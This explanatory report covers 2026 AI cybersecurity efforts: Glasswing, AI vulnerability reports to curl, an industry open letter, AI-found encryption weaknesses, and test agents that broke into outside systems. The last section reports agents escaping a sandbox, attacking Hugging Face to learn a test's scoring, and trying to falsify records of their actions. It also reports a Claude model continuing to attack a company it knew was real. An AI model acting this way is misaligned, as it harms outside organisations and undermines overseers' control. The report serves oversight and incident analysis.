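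The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, signed up in late October. In May a third party had already run Mythos Preview on curl's code and found a single vulnerability, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. On 5 November OSS Scanner sent the maintainers an automated email with 45 supposed vulnerabilities.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he and his colleagues ultimately confirmed five of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs with no effect on security, and three weren't bugs. The last report described curl's correct behaviour as a flaw, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

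Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, while curl's maintainers confirmed 11%. The two groups of findings aren't comparable, because the firms concentrate on flaws that look serious and Claude had rated 44 of the 45 curl findings as low severity. Curl had also recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but far too long and "way too eager" to treat bugs as security problems. Many came with a suggested patch, but his team usually had to write the fix themselves.

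All 41 real problems needed work, and eleven were still open when Stenberg wrote. Most were theoretical faults that no user had run into. He said his team might reconsider taking part if the findings continued to be this trivial. Curl has an experienced team that asked for the reports and was free to decline them. A volunteer running a project alone would have to read just as many reports without help.

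In August, Anthropic announced the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers a further $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that patch open-source software, automate that work or try new ways of making the software secure. Credits may help a maintainer write patches faster, but they don't pay anyone to read 45 long reports. The $4 million in cash from April is small by comparison.

### Who gets in

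On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was admitting about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. The new group included providers of power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company also said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

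Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the expansion was a good move but asked, in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, whether AI companies should set the terms of such partnerships and decide whom to invite. Governments have traditionally organised this kind of cooperation with industry. An agency that protects the public has to consider a small town's water supplier, while a company can choose partners that are easy to work with or likely to become customers.

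Nothing published about Glasswing suggests that Anthropic chose its partners for commercial reasons. Its stated criterion, the number of people an attack could harm, is sensible but favours large organisations. Ji doubted how much the project would help those with few resources, and noted that operators of critical infrastructure find patching especially hard. For example, a hospital that lacks the staff to install the updates it already receives gains little from learning about more flaws.

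Anthropic seems to accept part of this criticism. At the launch it wrote that an independent body with members from government and industry might be the best long-term home for such projects. Governments have also gained some influence over access. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government before the June expansion, and in August it described further admissions to Glasswing as a collaboration with its government partners. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was still negotiating the terms of its access with Anthropic in June. Some private firms had been using the tool since April.

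### From a closed programme to a product

Glasswing soon became part of Anthropic's ordinary business. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026) announced that business customers could run Claude Security on Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Customers select code they own, Mythos 5 scans it in the background, and they receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, which a person must approve. Because customers don't talk to the model directly, an attacker who opened an account could not ask it for a working attack. The attacker could still try to pass off someone else's code as their own to get a useful list of its flaws.

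Security professionals who need the model itself can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which vets them and then removes some of the safeguards. On 6 October, six months after Glasswing's launch, the company divided the programme into three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into one of them.

The Decoder had pointed out in June that Anthropic was both warning the world about models like Mythos and selling protection against them. This is a conflict of interest, since a frightening announcement also works as advertising. That doesn't make the warning false, and UK AISI's independent tests support at least some of it. But the conflict is a reason to treat the company's counts of flaws with more caution than the tests by outsiders.

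OpenAI faces the same conflict. In May it launched Daybreak, which ITPro described as OpenAI's version of Glasswing. Daybreak combined GPT-5.5 with Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for finding and fixing flaws in code, and was meant to help developers find bugs and build protections into software from the start. OpenAI said it would verify users and match its safeguards to the risk. In late August it promised subsidised access to its Daybreak models for public bodies, non-profits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure.

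OpenAI is not among Glasswing's named launch partners, and Anthropic's announcements from April to August describe no division of work between the two programmes. Some coordination would help maintainers, because if both companies scan the same popular library, its volunteers may receive two long reports on one bug. Anthropic alone has produced well over a thousand duplicates of its own findings. The US government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse removes such duplicates, and Anthropic says it supports that effort. To share a queue there, each company would have to show the government its findings, but would not have to give the other company access to its model.

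### The open letter of August 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated publicly on 27 August, when OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, and Anthropic signed it. Google, Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike, IBM and Oracle also signed. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* put the number of signatories at nearly 130.

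The signatories warned that attacks using AI would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. They addressed requests to four groups:

- **Every organisation** should make cyber defence an immediate priority for its leaders and repair the most dangerous weaknesses first. It should give people and programs only the permissions they need. Where it can't patch a system without interrupting an essential service, it should protect the system in some other way.
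- **Security firms and their technology partners** should keep testing defences against the most capable models and help operators of critical infrastructure install the results. They should judge progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work.
- **Governments** should share intelligence that defenders can act on and coordinate the response to attacks across borders. They should pay for defence at essential services that can't afford it, widen defenders' access to AI, and impose costs on attackers.
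- **Frontier AI companies** should give defenders access to models, along with "significant funding", training and practical help. They should report flaws privately, verify the fixes and share threat assessments with governments and open-source maintainers. They should also make sure that people can trace what an AI agent did and hold someone accountable for it.

The letter's request about agents came a few weeks after security failures at its two best-known signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic then found that its own models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* reported the letter together with these incidents, but the letter itself doesn't mention them. Its appeal to every other organisation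 to raise its standards would have been more credible if the two companies had admitted that their own had failed.

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* noted that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no specific investments. This means there is no promise to hold them to, but it probably also helps explain why so many companies signed. A bank, a cloud provider and an AI developer can all agree that hospitals need better protection, but would have argued for months over who should pay and how much.

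SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI made three commitments of its own alongside the letter: the subsidised access to Daybreak, a programme in which companies work with authorised partners to test their defences using OpenAI's models and report weaknesses privately, and continued publication of security tools and findings. SecurityWeek gives no figure for the subsidy, so it could be small or substantial.

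Many signatories sell what they recommend. AI developers would gain customers if every organisation adopted AI for defence, and security firms would gain if governments paid for it. Still, much of the advice, such as stronger access controls and replacing old systems, requires no AI. The signatories also told organisations to use cheaper models for most of the work and keep the most advanced ones for the hardest problems, which suggests that selling expensive models was not their only aim.

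Some of what the signatories asked for has since happened. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra when it released the model in September, and Anthropic opened its three tiers of access and launched OSS Scanner in October. These steps are hard to credit to the letter, because Anthropic had announced the expansion of its verification programme six days before it, and both companies were already running programmes for defenders in the spring. The requests to governments would be a better test of the letter's influence, since meeting them would take public money and staff, and the US government had recently been cutting CISA.

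## The December 2026 warning about encryption

On 2 December 2026, three months after the open letter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google issued another joint statement, this time with Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle. The companies backed a US government call for organisations to replace older encryption. The NSA had announced the same day that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use. Neither the government nor the companies said what the discoveries were.

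Most of the flaws that Claude found through Project Glasswing were mistakes in particular programs, which maintainers could patch. An encryption method is mathematics that a great many products share, so if it turns out to be weak, all of them have to switch to another method, which takes years.

### How public-key encryption works

Two people can exchange secret messages if they agree on a key beforehand, but a customer and an online shop usually haven't had a chance to do so. Public-key encryption solves this problem with a pair of keys. The shop publishes one, and anyone can use it to encrypt a message. Only the other key, which the shop keeps private, can decrypt that message.

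RSA, which dates from 1977 and takes its name from its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, is the best-known method. With very small numbers it works like this:

1. The shop picks two prime numbers, p = 61 and q = 53, and keeps them secret. It multiplies them to get n = 3233.
2. It picks another number, e = 17, and publishes n and e. Together they are the public key.
3. It calculates (p − 1) × (q − 1) = 60 × 52 = 3120. Then it looks for a number d such that 17 × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3120. The answer is d = 2753, because 17 × 2753 = 46,801, which is 15 × 3120 + 1. This is the private key.

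Suppose a customer wants to send the number 65. She raises 65 to the power of 17, divides by 3233, and sends the remainder, which is 2790. The shop raises 2790 to the power of 2753, divides by 3233, and gets a remainder of 65.

An eavesdropper sees 2790 and knows n and e, but needs d. Calculating d requires the number 3120, which is easy to get from p and q. So the eavesdropper tries to split 3233 into its two primes, dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The sixteenth prime, 53, goes in exactly 61 times. The eavesdropper can now repeat the shop's third step to get d, which is 2753, and read the customer's message and every other message sent to that shop.

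Real keys are safe from this because n is enormous. In RSA-2048, a common version, n has about 617 digits, and there is no known practical way to factor it on an ordinary computer, as Business Standard's *Explained* points out. But nobody has proved that a fast way doesn't exist, so a mathematical discovery alone could break RSA. That is why people who depend on RSA worry about AI models that do original mathematics.

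The public record before December gave little sign of such a discovery. In September the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis used Claude to help factor an 896-bit number from an old RSA challenge. The factoring took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips and did not produce a faster method, according to The Business Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*.

A break in RSA wouldn't expose everything. Browsers and websites generally use public-key methods only to set up a connection, then switch to a faster cipher such as AES, in which both sides hold the same secret key. Many connections use elliptic-curve cryptography, which does the same job as RSA but relies on a different mathematical problem. However, public-key methods also produce digital signatures, which let a computer check that a software update comes from its maker. Someone who could forge these signatures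 could disguise malware as an official update.

### Why organisations are replacing it

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor discovered that a quantum computer, a machine that calculates with quantum particles, could factor large numbers far faster than an ordinary computer. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve encryption. No such machine exists, but estimates of the size it would need have fallen. Craig Gidney of Google calculated in 2025 that fewer than a million qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, could factor an RSA-2048 key in under a week. Estimates a few years earlier were around 20 million, Jacobs notes in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*. The largest machines mentioned in that article have about a thousand qubits.

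A paper of 23 November 2026 described how AI-assisted optimisation could make a quantum attack on RSA-2048 more efficient, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*.

An intelligence service can copy a foreign ministry's encrypted traffic in 2026, store it, and decrypt it in 2036 if a suitable quantum computer exists by then. This tactic is usually called "harvest now, decrypt later". If the ministry changes its encryption in 2030, it protects only what it sends from then on. US agencies warned about this publicly in NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), long before AI companies disclosed anything.

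Post-quantum cryptography is encryption designed to withstand attacks from both ordinary and quantum computers. It runs on existing phones and servers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published three standards in August 2024, which Mondaq's *migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography* describes as mandatory for federal systems. The two most relevant here are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

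ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. The underlying problem is like solving a long list of school algebra equations with hundreds of unknowns and a small error deliberately added to each equation. A computer could solve the equations in moments without the errors, but no known method is fast enough when the errors are included. Both schemes use structured lattices, in which the numbers follow a pattern that keeps keys small and calculations quick. An attacker may find a way to exploit that pattern.

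The new methods also send more data. Setting up a key takes 2,272 bytes with a common version of ML-KEM and 64 with a modern elliptic-curve method, according to *Prepping for post-quantum*, a tutorial on Cloudflare's blog (Patton and Schwabe, 2025). A laptop can easily handle the difference, but engineers have had to rework network software designed for tiny messages. Old equipment is harder to update. Some devices check the signature on their own software with a method built into the hardware, and the owner may have to buy a new device to change it.

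Progress so far has been uneven. In 2025, post-quantum encryption protected over 35% of human (non-bot) web traffic through Cloudflare. By December 2026, Cloudflare put the share at 73%, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. That figure excludes signatures, where the change started later, and doesn't measure adoption in hospital equipment or internal company networks.

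The White House's June memo, *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), sets deadlines for federal systems other than national security systems. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the most important systems must change how they agree on keys by the end of 2030 and their signatures by the end of 2031, and the remaining systems should follow by 2035. Changing key agreement first makes sense because stored messages are already at risk, while a forger gains little from faking a signature on a message that people read and acted on ten years ago.

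### Anthropic's papers of 30 November

Anthropic had been publishing on this subject since the summer. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and a second attack on a simplified version of AES. Neither attack affected systems in use.

On 30 November the company released four papers on lattices and credited the results to an unreleased Claude model. The main paper presents a quantum algorithm for some of the structured problems related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the paper's main claims were also translated into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. That makes a mathematical error less likely, but people still have to work out what the theorem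 means for real systems.

Anthropic's algorithm becomes faster than earlier ones as the problem grows, but only at sizes far beyond those that anyone uses. Suppose, for illustration, that one method needs 2ⁿ steps and another needs n¹⁰⁰, where n is the size of the problem. At n = 256, the first needs 2²⁵⁶ steps and the second needs 2⁸⁰⁰, so the second is far slower. It becomes faster only once n passes about 1,000.

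The attack would require an impractical amount of computation at the sizes used in practice. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers from institutions including MIT and Stanford, calculated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be nowhere near enough to break the smallest versions of the two standards. That number has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

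The standards also scale in a way that gives the algorithm less to exploit. ML-KEM and ML-DSA build their lattices from blocks of size 256, and they add more blocks for stronger security instead of enlarging them. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026), the panel found that security would grow much more slowly than people had believed only if the blocks got bigger. Anthropic found no new attack that works without a quantum computer, and no attack on unstructured lattices. The other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower to use.

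Anthropic still rated ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key methods available. But it wrote that its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen and called the result "a limited signal" that someone might find weaknesses in future. The panel expected researchers to improve the attack soon but did not know whether improvements could ever threaten real keys. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a panel member, thought the gap remained very large, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits said that nobody can test attacks of this kind because the machine needed to run them doesn't exist yet, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

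The panel urged everyone to keep moving to post-quantum encryption despite the possible weakness, because organisations that stopped would stay on RSA and elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It recommended choosing the highest security level that each application can support and combining methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to defeat both. It also wanted systems built so that engineers can quickly swap one method for another (crypto-agility), and asked NIST to standardise a wider range of methods, even if some are less efficient. Steven Murdoch of University College London pointed out that lattices have "no obvious replacement" if they fail.

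### How the rumours started

Anthropic had shown its results to several panel members on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and had sent drafts to the US government. Anthropic allows 45 or 90 days before publishing software flaws, but in this case there was nothing to patch, and the cryptographers mainly needed time to check the mathematics.

The secret leaked anyway. On 26 November the journal Nature ran a story speculating about a breakthrough. The next day the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major result was coming and would not endanger systems in use. On Sunday 29 November Weis posted a link to the panel's website, where the panel promised a response to a significant incident. The same day, an organiser of a cryptography workshop at MIT renamed a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". People online concluded that an AI lab had broken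 RSA-2048, and Elon Musk wrote that he had heard this from a few people. Germany's cybersecurity agency began examining the claim.

Weis said that the panel was independent of Anthropic and that his post was not an announcement. Anthropic published the papers the next day, and they had nothing to do with breaking RSA. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that experts told CNN that missing information had caused needless panic online and in boardrooms.

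Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received an advance copy, reassured the public that the result did not affect major cryptocurrencies. He later asked why Anthropic had left that to "random folks like me", according to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026). Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, put more of the blame on the commentators, who could have waited for the papers.

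Kobeissi's complaint is fair. An Anthropic employee had fed the rumour, and by Sunday the company knew that its result threatened no deployed system. It could have said so publicly in one sentence without helping attackers. Still, the expert review worked well. Independent specialists studied the claim in private and published their conclusions on the same day as the papers, so readers did not have to rely on Anthropic's description of its own work.

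### The statements of 2 December

Two days later the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. These systems handle military, intelligence and other sensitive government work. The agency said that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptography in current use. It wrote that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed a significant threat to the systems that protect sensitive information. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) quotes the warning and the statements that followed.

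Under an accompanying advisory, operators should list everywhere they use cryptography and start with changes that protect the most systems quickly. They should update their web servers, replace certificates and signatures, and install new software. If a system can't yet run post-quantum methods, they should isolate it, monitor it and temporarily fall back on CNSA 1.0, the NSA's previous list of approved algorithms, according to UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*. CNSA 1.0 relies on RSA and elliptic curves with longer keys, so the NSA evidently did not yet regard those methods as worthless.

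The advisory still recommended the strongest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both were already on the NSA's current list, CNSA 2.0, which Stern (2026) had presented at a conference in March, noting that major revisions were unlikely. The NSA therefore continued to support structured lattices two days after Anthropic had reported losing some confidence in them.

Much of the advice would have come out eventually without any AI discovery. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms, so suppliers had 30 days left when the NSA published. The reason for the urgency, however, was new. Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, said this kind of statement from the NSA was "not business as usual".

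On the same day, the NSA signed a calmer statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The three agencies confirmed that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. But after consulting the companies, they judged that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to it. They expected criminals and hostile states to gain such abilities, and wanted government and industry to speed up their upgrades before that happened. The statement gave no timelines, technical requirements or details of the affected systems, according to the summary in The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

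Late that evening, the eight companies posted a statement on social media saying that they "strongly support" the government's guidance on moving to NIST's post-quantum standards and were helping organisations and governments make the change. Published accounts of the statement mention no deadline or sum of money, so it has the same weakness as the August open letter. But some of the signatories can do much of the work themselves. Apple and Microsoft supply operating systems, Google makes the Chrome browser, and Cloudflare and the cloud companies run a large share of the world's servers. When one of them turns on post-quantum encryption by default, millions of users get it without doing anything.

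### Why the government seemed to contradict itself

The NSA spoke of a significant threat that called for immediate action, while three agencies including the NSA denied an immediate and widespread threat. The statements differed partly because they addressed different audiences. The NSA was addressing people who must keep secrets for decades. If an adversary is storing their messages now, a method of attack that becomes practical in 2035 is already a problem. The three agencies were also addressing banks, hospitals and the public, who urgently needed to know whether their systems were still safe to use that week.

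The wording of the agencies' denial is consistent with a threat to one narrow use of encryption today, which would not be widespread, or a threat to all of RSA in ten years, which would not be immediate. It is also consistent with a discovery of little practical importance. The agencies gave outsiders no way to tell which they had in mind.

The warning came two days after Anthropic's papers, and many readers assumed that the NSA was talking about them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* cited the papers as an example of the advances behind the warning. Nicholas DiCola, an executive at the security company Zero Networks, told the same magazine that he thought the RSA-2048 rumour had prompted it. His explanation leaves out the agencies' own account, which was that companies had disclosed actual discoveries.

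### What is known about the undisclosed discoveries

The agencies have confirmed on the record that the disclosures took place and that the discoveries affect some cryptography in use. That description rules out little, because RSA, elliptic curves, AES and ML-KEM are all in use. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, also confirmed that his company had been told something. "Yes, it's a big deal," he wrote, adding that he couldn't give all the details yet.

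An anonymous US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published. The official declined to name the companies involved, according to the article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Anthropic and OpenAI did not respond to the Journal, and Google had no immediate comment.

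Prince's remark gives the official some support. On 1 December Cloudflare's researchers described Anthropic's papers as "purely theoretical" and harmless to deployed systems. Their chief executive called something a big deal a day later, so he probably meant something other than those papers, though he may just have chosen stronger words than his researchers.

The RSA-2048 rumour has much weaker support. Musk relayed what unnamed people had told him, and at the time no AI lab had publicly claimed to have broken RSA. Anthropic's papers don't support the rumour. The agencies neither named RSA as an affected method nor ruled it out.

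Almost everything else is unknown. The government has not said which companies came forward, whether they found one weakness or several, whether exploiting what they found would take a quantum computer, or how much an attack would cost. The companies published the lattice result in full but withheld this finding, perhaps because they consider it more dangerous or are waiting for someone to check it.

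### Who told whom

It is fairly clear that Anthropic first told selected cryptographers and the government about the lattice papers, and then told everyone else at once. AI companies told the US government about the undisclosed discoveries in private. The agencies and the companies assessed them together, someone briefed Cloudflare, and the public was told last and in the least detail. It isn't clear whether the AI companies told one another before they went to the government, or whether OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all knew the details when they signed the same statement.

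No published record shows that the companies used the Frontier Model Forum for this. The Forum's agreement would allow it in principle, because a model's ability to break encryption is a capability of concern. The Forum has given no public example for that category. The December disclosures show that companies will at least take such a finding to the government.

The role of allied governments is less clear. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, supported the NSA's warning and advised a measured approach. Germany's agency was still looking into the RSA claim that weekend, which suggests that it knew no more than the public. The same encryption methods protect European banks and ministries, so a disclosure to the US government alone would leave America's allies dependent on what the US government chose to share.

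The US government contributed authority that no company has. An AI developer can recommend better encryption, but the NSA oversees the security of the systems it addressed in the warning and sets the rules for what their owners may buy. It also employs cryptographers who can judge whether a claimed attack is sound. The three agencies promised to coordinate the upgrade with AI developers, chip makers, cloud companies and operators of critical infrastructure. They did not announce new funding, which smaller organisations may need more than coordination.

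The companies gave up little in return. They disclosed a finding that would have been dangerous to publish and endorsed a migration that was already official policy. Cloudflare and the cloud companies also sell services that make the migration easier. No company had to show its model to a competitor or slow its own research.

### Warning without details

Coordinated disclosure ordinarily keeps a flaw private until a patch is ready. The December warning was different because the remedy already existed. NIST had published its replacement standards more than two years earlier, so an organisation can replace RSA without knowing of any new weakness in it, though installing the replacement everywhere takes time.

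The best argument for secrecy is that operators could act on the NSA's checklist without the details, while an attacker with the details could start work long before most systems had changed. Even naming the weakened method would help attackers, since others with capable models would know where to look. The risk is greater because no upgrade can protect data that adversaries have already copied. Philip Reiner, who heads the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, said in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* that the labs had disclosed responsibly. He also urged AI companies to guard their models like national security assets.

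The first argument against secrecy is that the same operators need to know what is weak to decide what to replace first. A hospital with two engineers can't replace all its encryption at once. If the problem lies in signatures, it should start with software updates, and if it lies in key agreement, with patient records that cross the internet. The NSA's general advice doesn't settle which should come first. Vague warnings also encourage people to spread rumours, as they had the weekend before, and then to take the next warning less seriously.

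Outsiders must also trust organisations with interests of their own. AI companies benefit when people believe that their models can do what mathematicians can't. The NSA's conflict of interest is more awkward, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. It could exploit a weakness that only it and a few companies understand for as long as other countries remain exposed. There is no evidence that the NSA has used the discoveries in this way, and it made doing so harder by warning people to replace their encryption. But the conflict is a reason not to leave the decision about publication to the agency alone.

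Secrecy was probably right for the first weeks. The case for it weakens with time, since other laboratories may find the same thing, and sooner now that they know it exists. Prince's "yet" implies that details will come, but neither the agencies nor the companies have given a date.

The companies could meanwhile do more to earn trust without helping attackers. They could publish a hash of each finding, as Anthropic does for software flaws, so that anyone could later check what they had known in December. They could also show the findings confidentially to independent cryptographers from several countries and let them publish a verdict on how serious the problem is. Anthropic had just done this with its lattice papers, where far less was at stake.

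## The 2026 agent break-ins and who was told

The encryption discoveries reflected well on the AI companies that disclosed them. A few months earlier, developers had more embarrassing news to report: AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and some of the victims hadn't noticed.

An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line. To measure how well an agent can hack, developers give it a practice target and switch off some of the safeguards in the version customers use. They rely on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the agent away from real systems, but in these incidents the agents reached the internet.

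### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and agents stuck on those tasks accounted for most of what followed.

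On 8 July agents got onto the internet through a server in OpenAI's research network. They were meant to work separately but had begun leaving one another messages on that server. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them pass the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems, starting with users' login credentials that anyone could find online. OpenAI's technical report says they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

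The agents gained nothing by this. They had already worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks, and OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted those answers. But they wrongly believed that a second check would disqualify them, so they kept looking for a way around it.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut the attackers out and went public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, that the company didn't know which model was behind it, and that it had informed law enforcement. American developers had given selected defenders special access to their models that spring, but Hugging Face's investigators couldn't use leading commercial models to analyse the attack. The models' safeguards blocked their requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The investigators switched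 to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, one of the Chinese labs that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's internal network. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI published its first account the next day.

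The two companies identified the attacker on the day they compared evidence. It isn't clear when Hugging Face first noticed the name of OpenAI's server. If it had the name by 17 July, the companies could have identified the attacker that day by exchanging technical traces, and OpenAI might have stopped the agents before they took over more of its own network.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

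In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts during other tests. It promised to keep notifying the services' owners directly. The agents had used an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal as a base. The technical report names Modal but calls another service only "Organization 1".

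### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had set up, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
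- On 5 July, after the server that agents were using for messages had crashed, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, reported a flaw in its software to the maker, JFrog, on 6 July, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

The agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some of the signs could have led it to respond earlier. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it revised that monitoring after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

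In early July OpenAI treated the problem as a software flaw, so it told the software's maker. The episode also showed that agents would take over their developer's own infrastructure to pass a test. Other developers run similar tests and could have used that warning two weeks before the public announcement.

### What the outside investigators saw

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of the break-in. It also invited two non-profits to examine why the agents had behaved as they did: METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI and the two non-profits published separate reports on 26 August.

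The team had two people from METR and one from Redwood. OpenAI planned for them to spend two days at its offices, but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, for six days in total. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used around $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

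METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 joined the attack. Some acted as coordinators and handed out tasks. Agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment but did it anyway. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and in about 7% of the transcripts they succeeded, though only in small trials.

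The non-profits that investigated also found that the agents broke in mostly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had said in July that its models broke in to get the test's solutions. Hiding the solutions more carefully wouldn't prevent another break-in by an agent that already has them.

OpenAI limited the investigators to seven agreed questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. It didn't allow them to assess its safeguards, the events in May, the later attack on its own network, or how well it had handled the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. In return, the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important, and they wrote that it hadn't, apart from the cuts marked in the text.

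The investigators had no access to the main model involved, an internal research model to which OpenAI had restricted access. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a thorough investigation needs the ability to run the models, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data. In this case, METR had the interviews and most of the transcripts.

The transcripts were too long for the team to read without AI, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that had taken part in the attack. Redwood Research acknowledges in its version of the report that the model made mistakes the team took a while to notice, and that they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

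METR depends on companies for access. It admits that while drafting the report it was aware that developers might stop inviting outside researchers, and that this influenced some of its decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. This is a good reason to also have investigators who don't need an invitation, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, which can legally demand documents and is conducting an inquiry into several AI developers. Because the METR and Redwood team couldn't examine how OpenAI handled the incident, the public account of whom the company told, and when, still comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

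### How one disclosure led to others

Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It looked through 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. It attacked the real company and gained access to several hundred rows of data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it continued.
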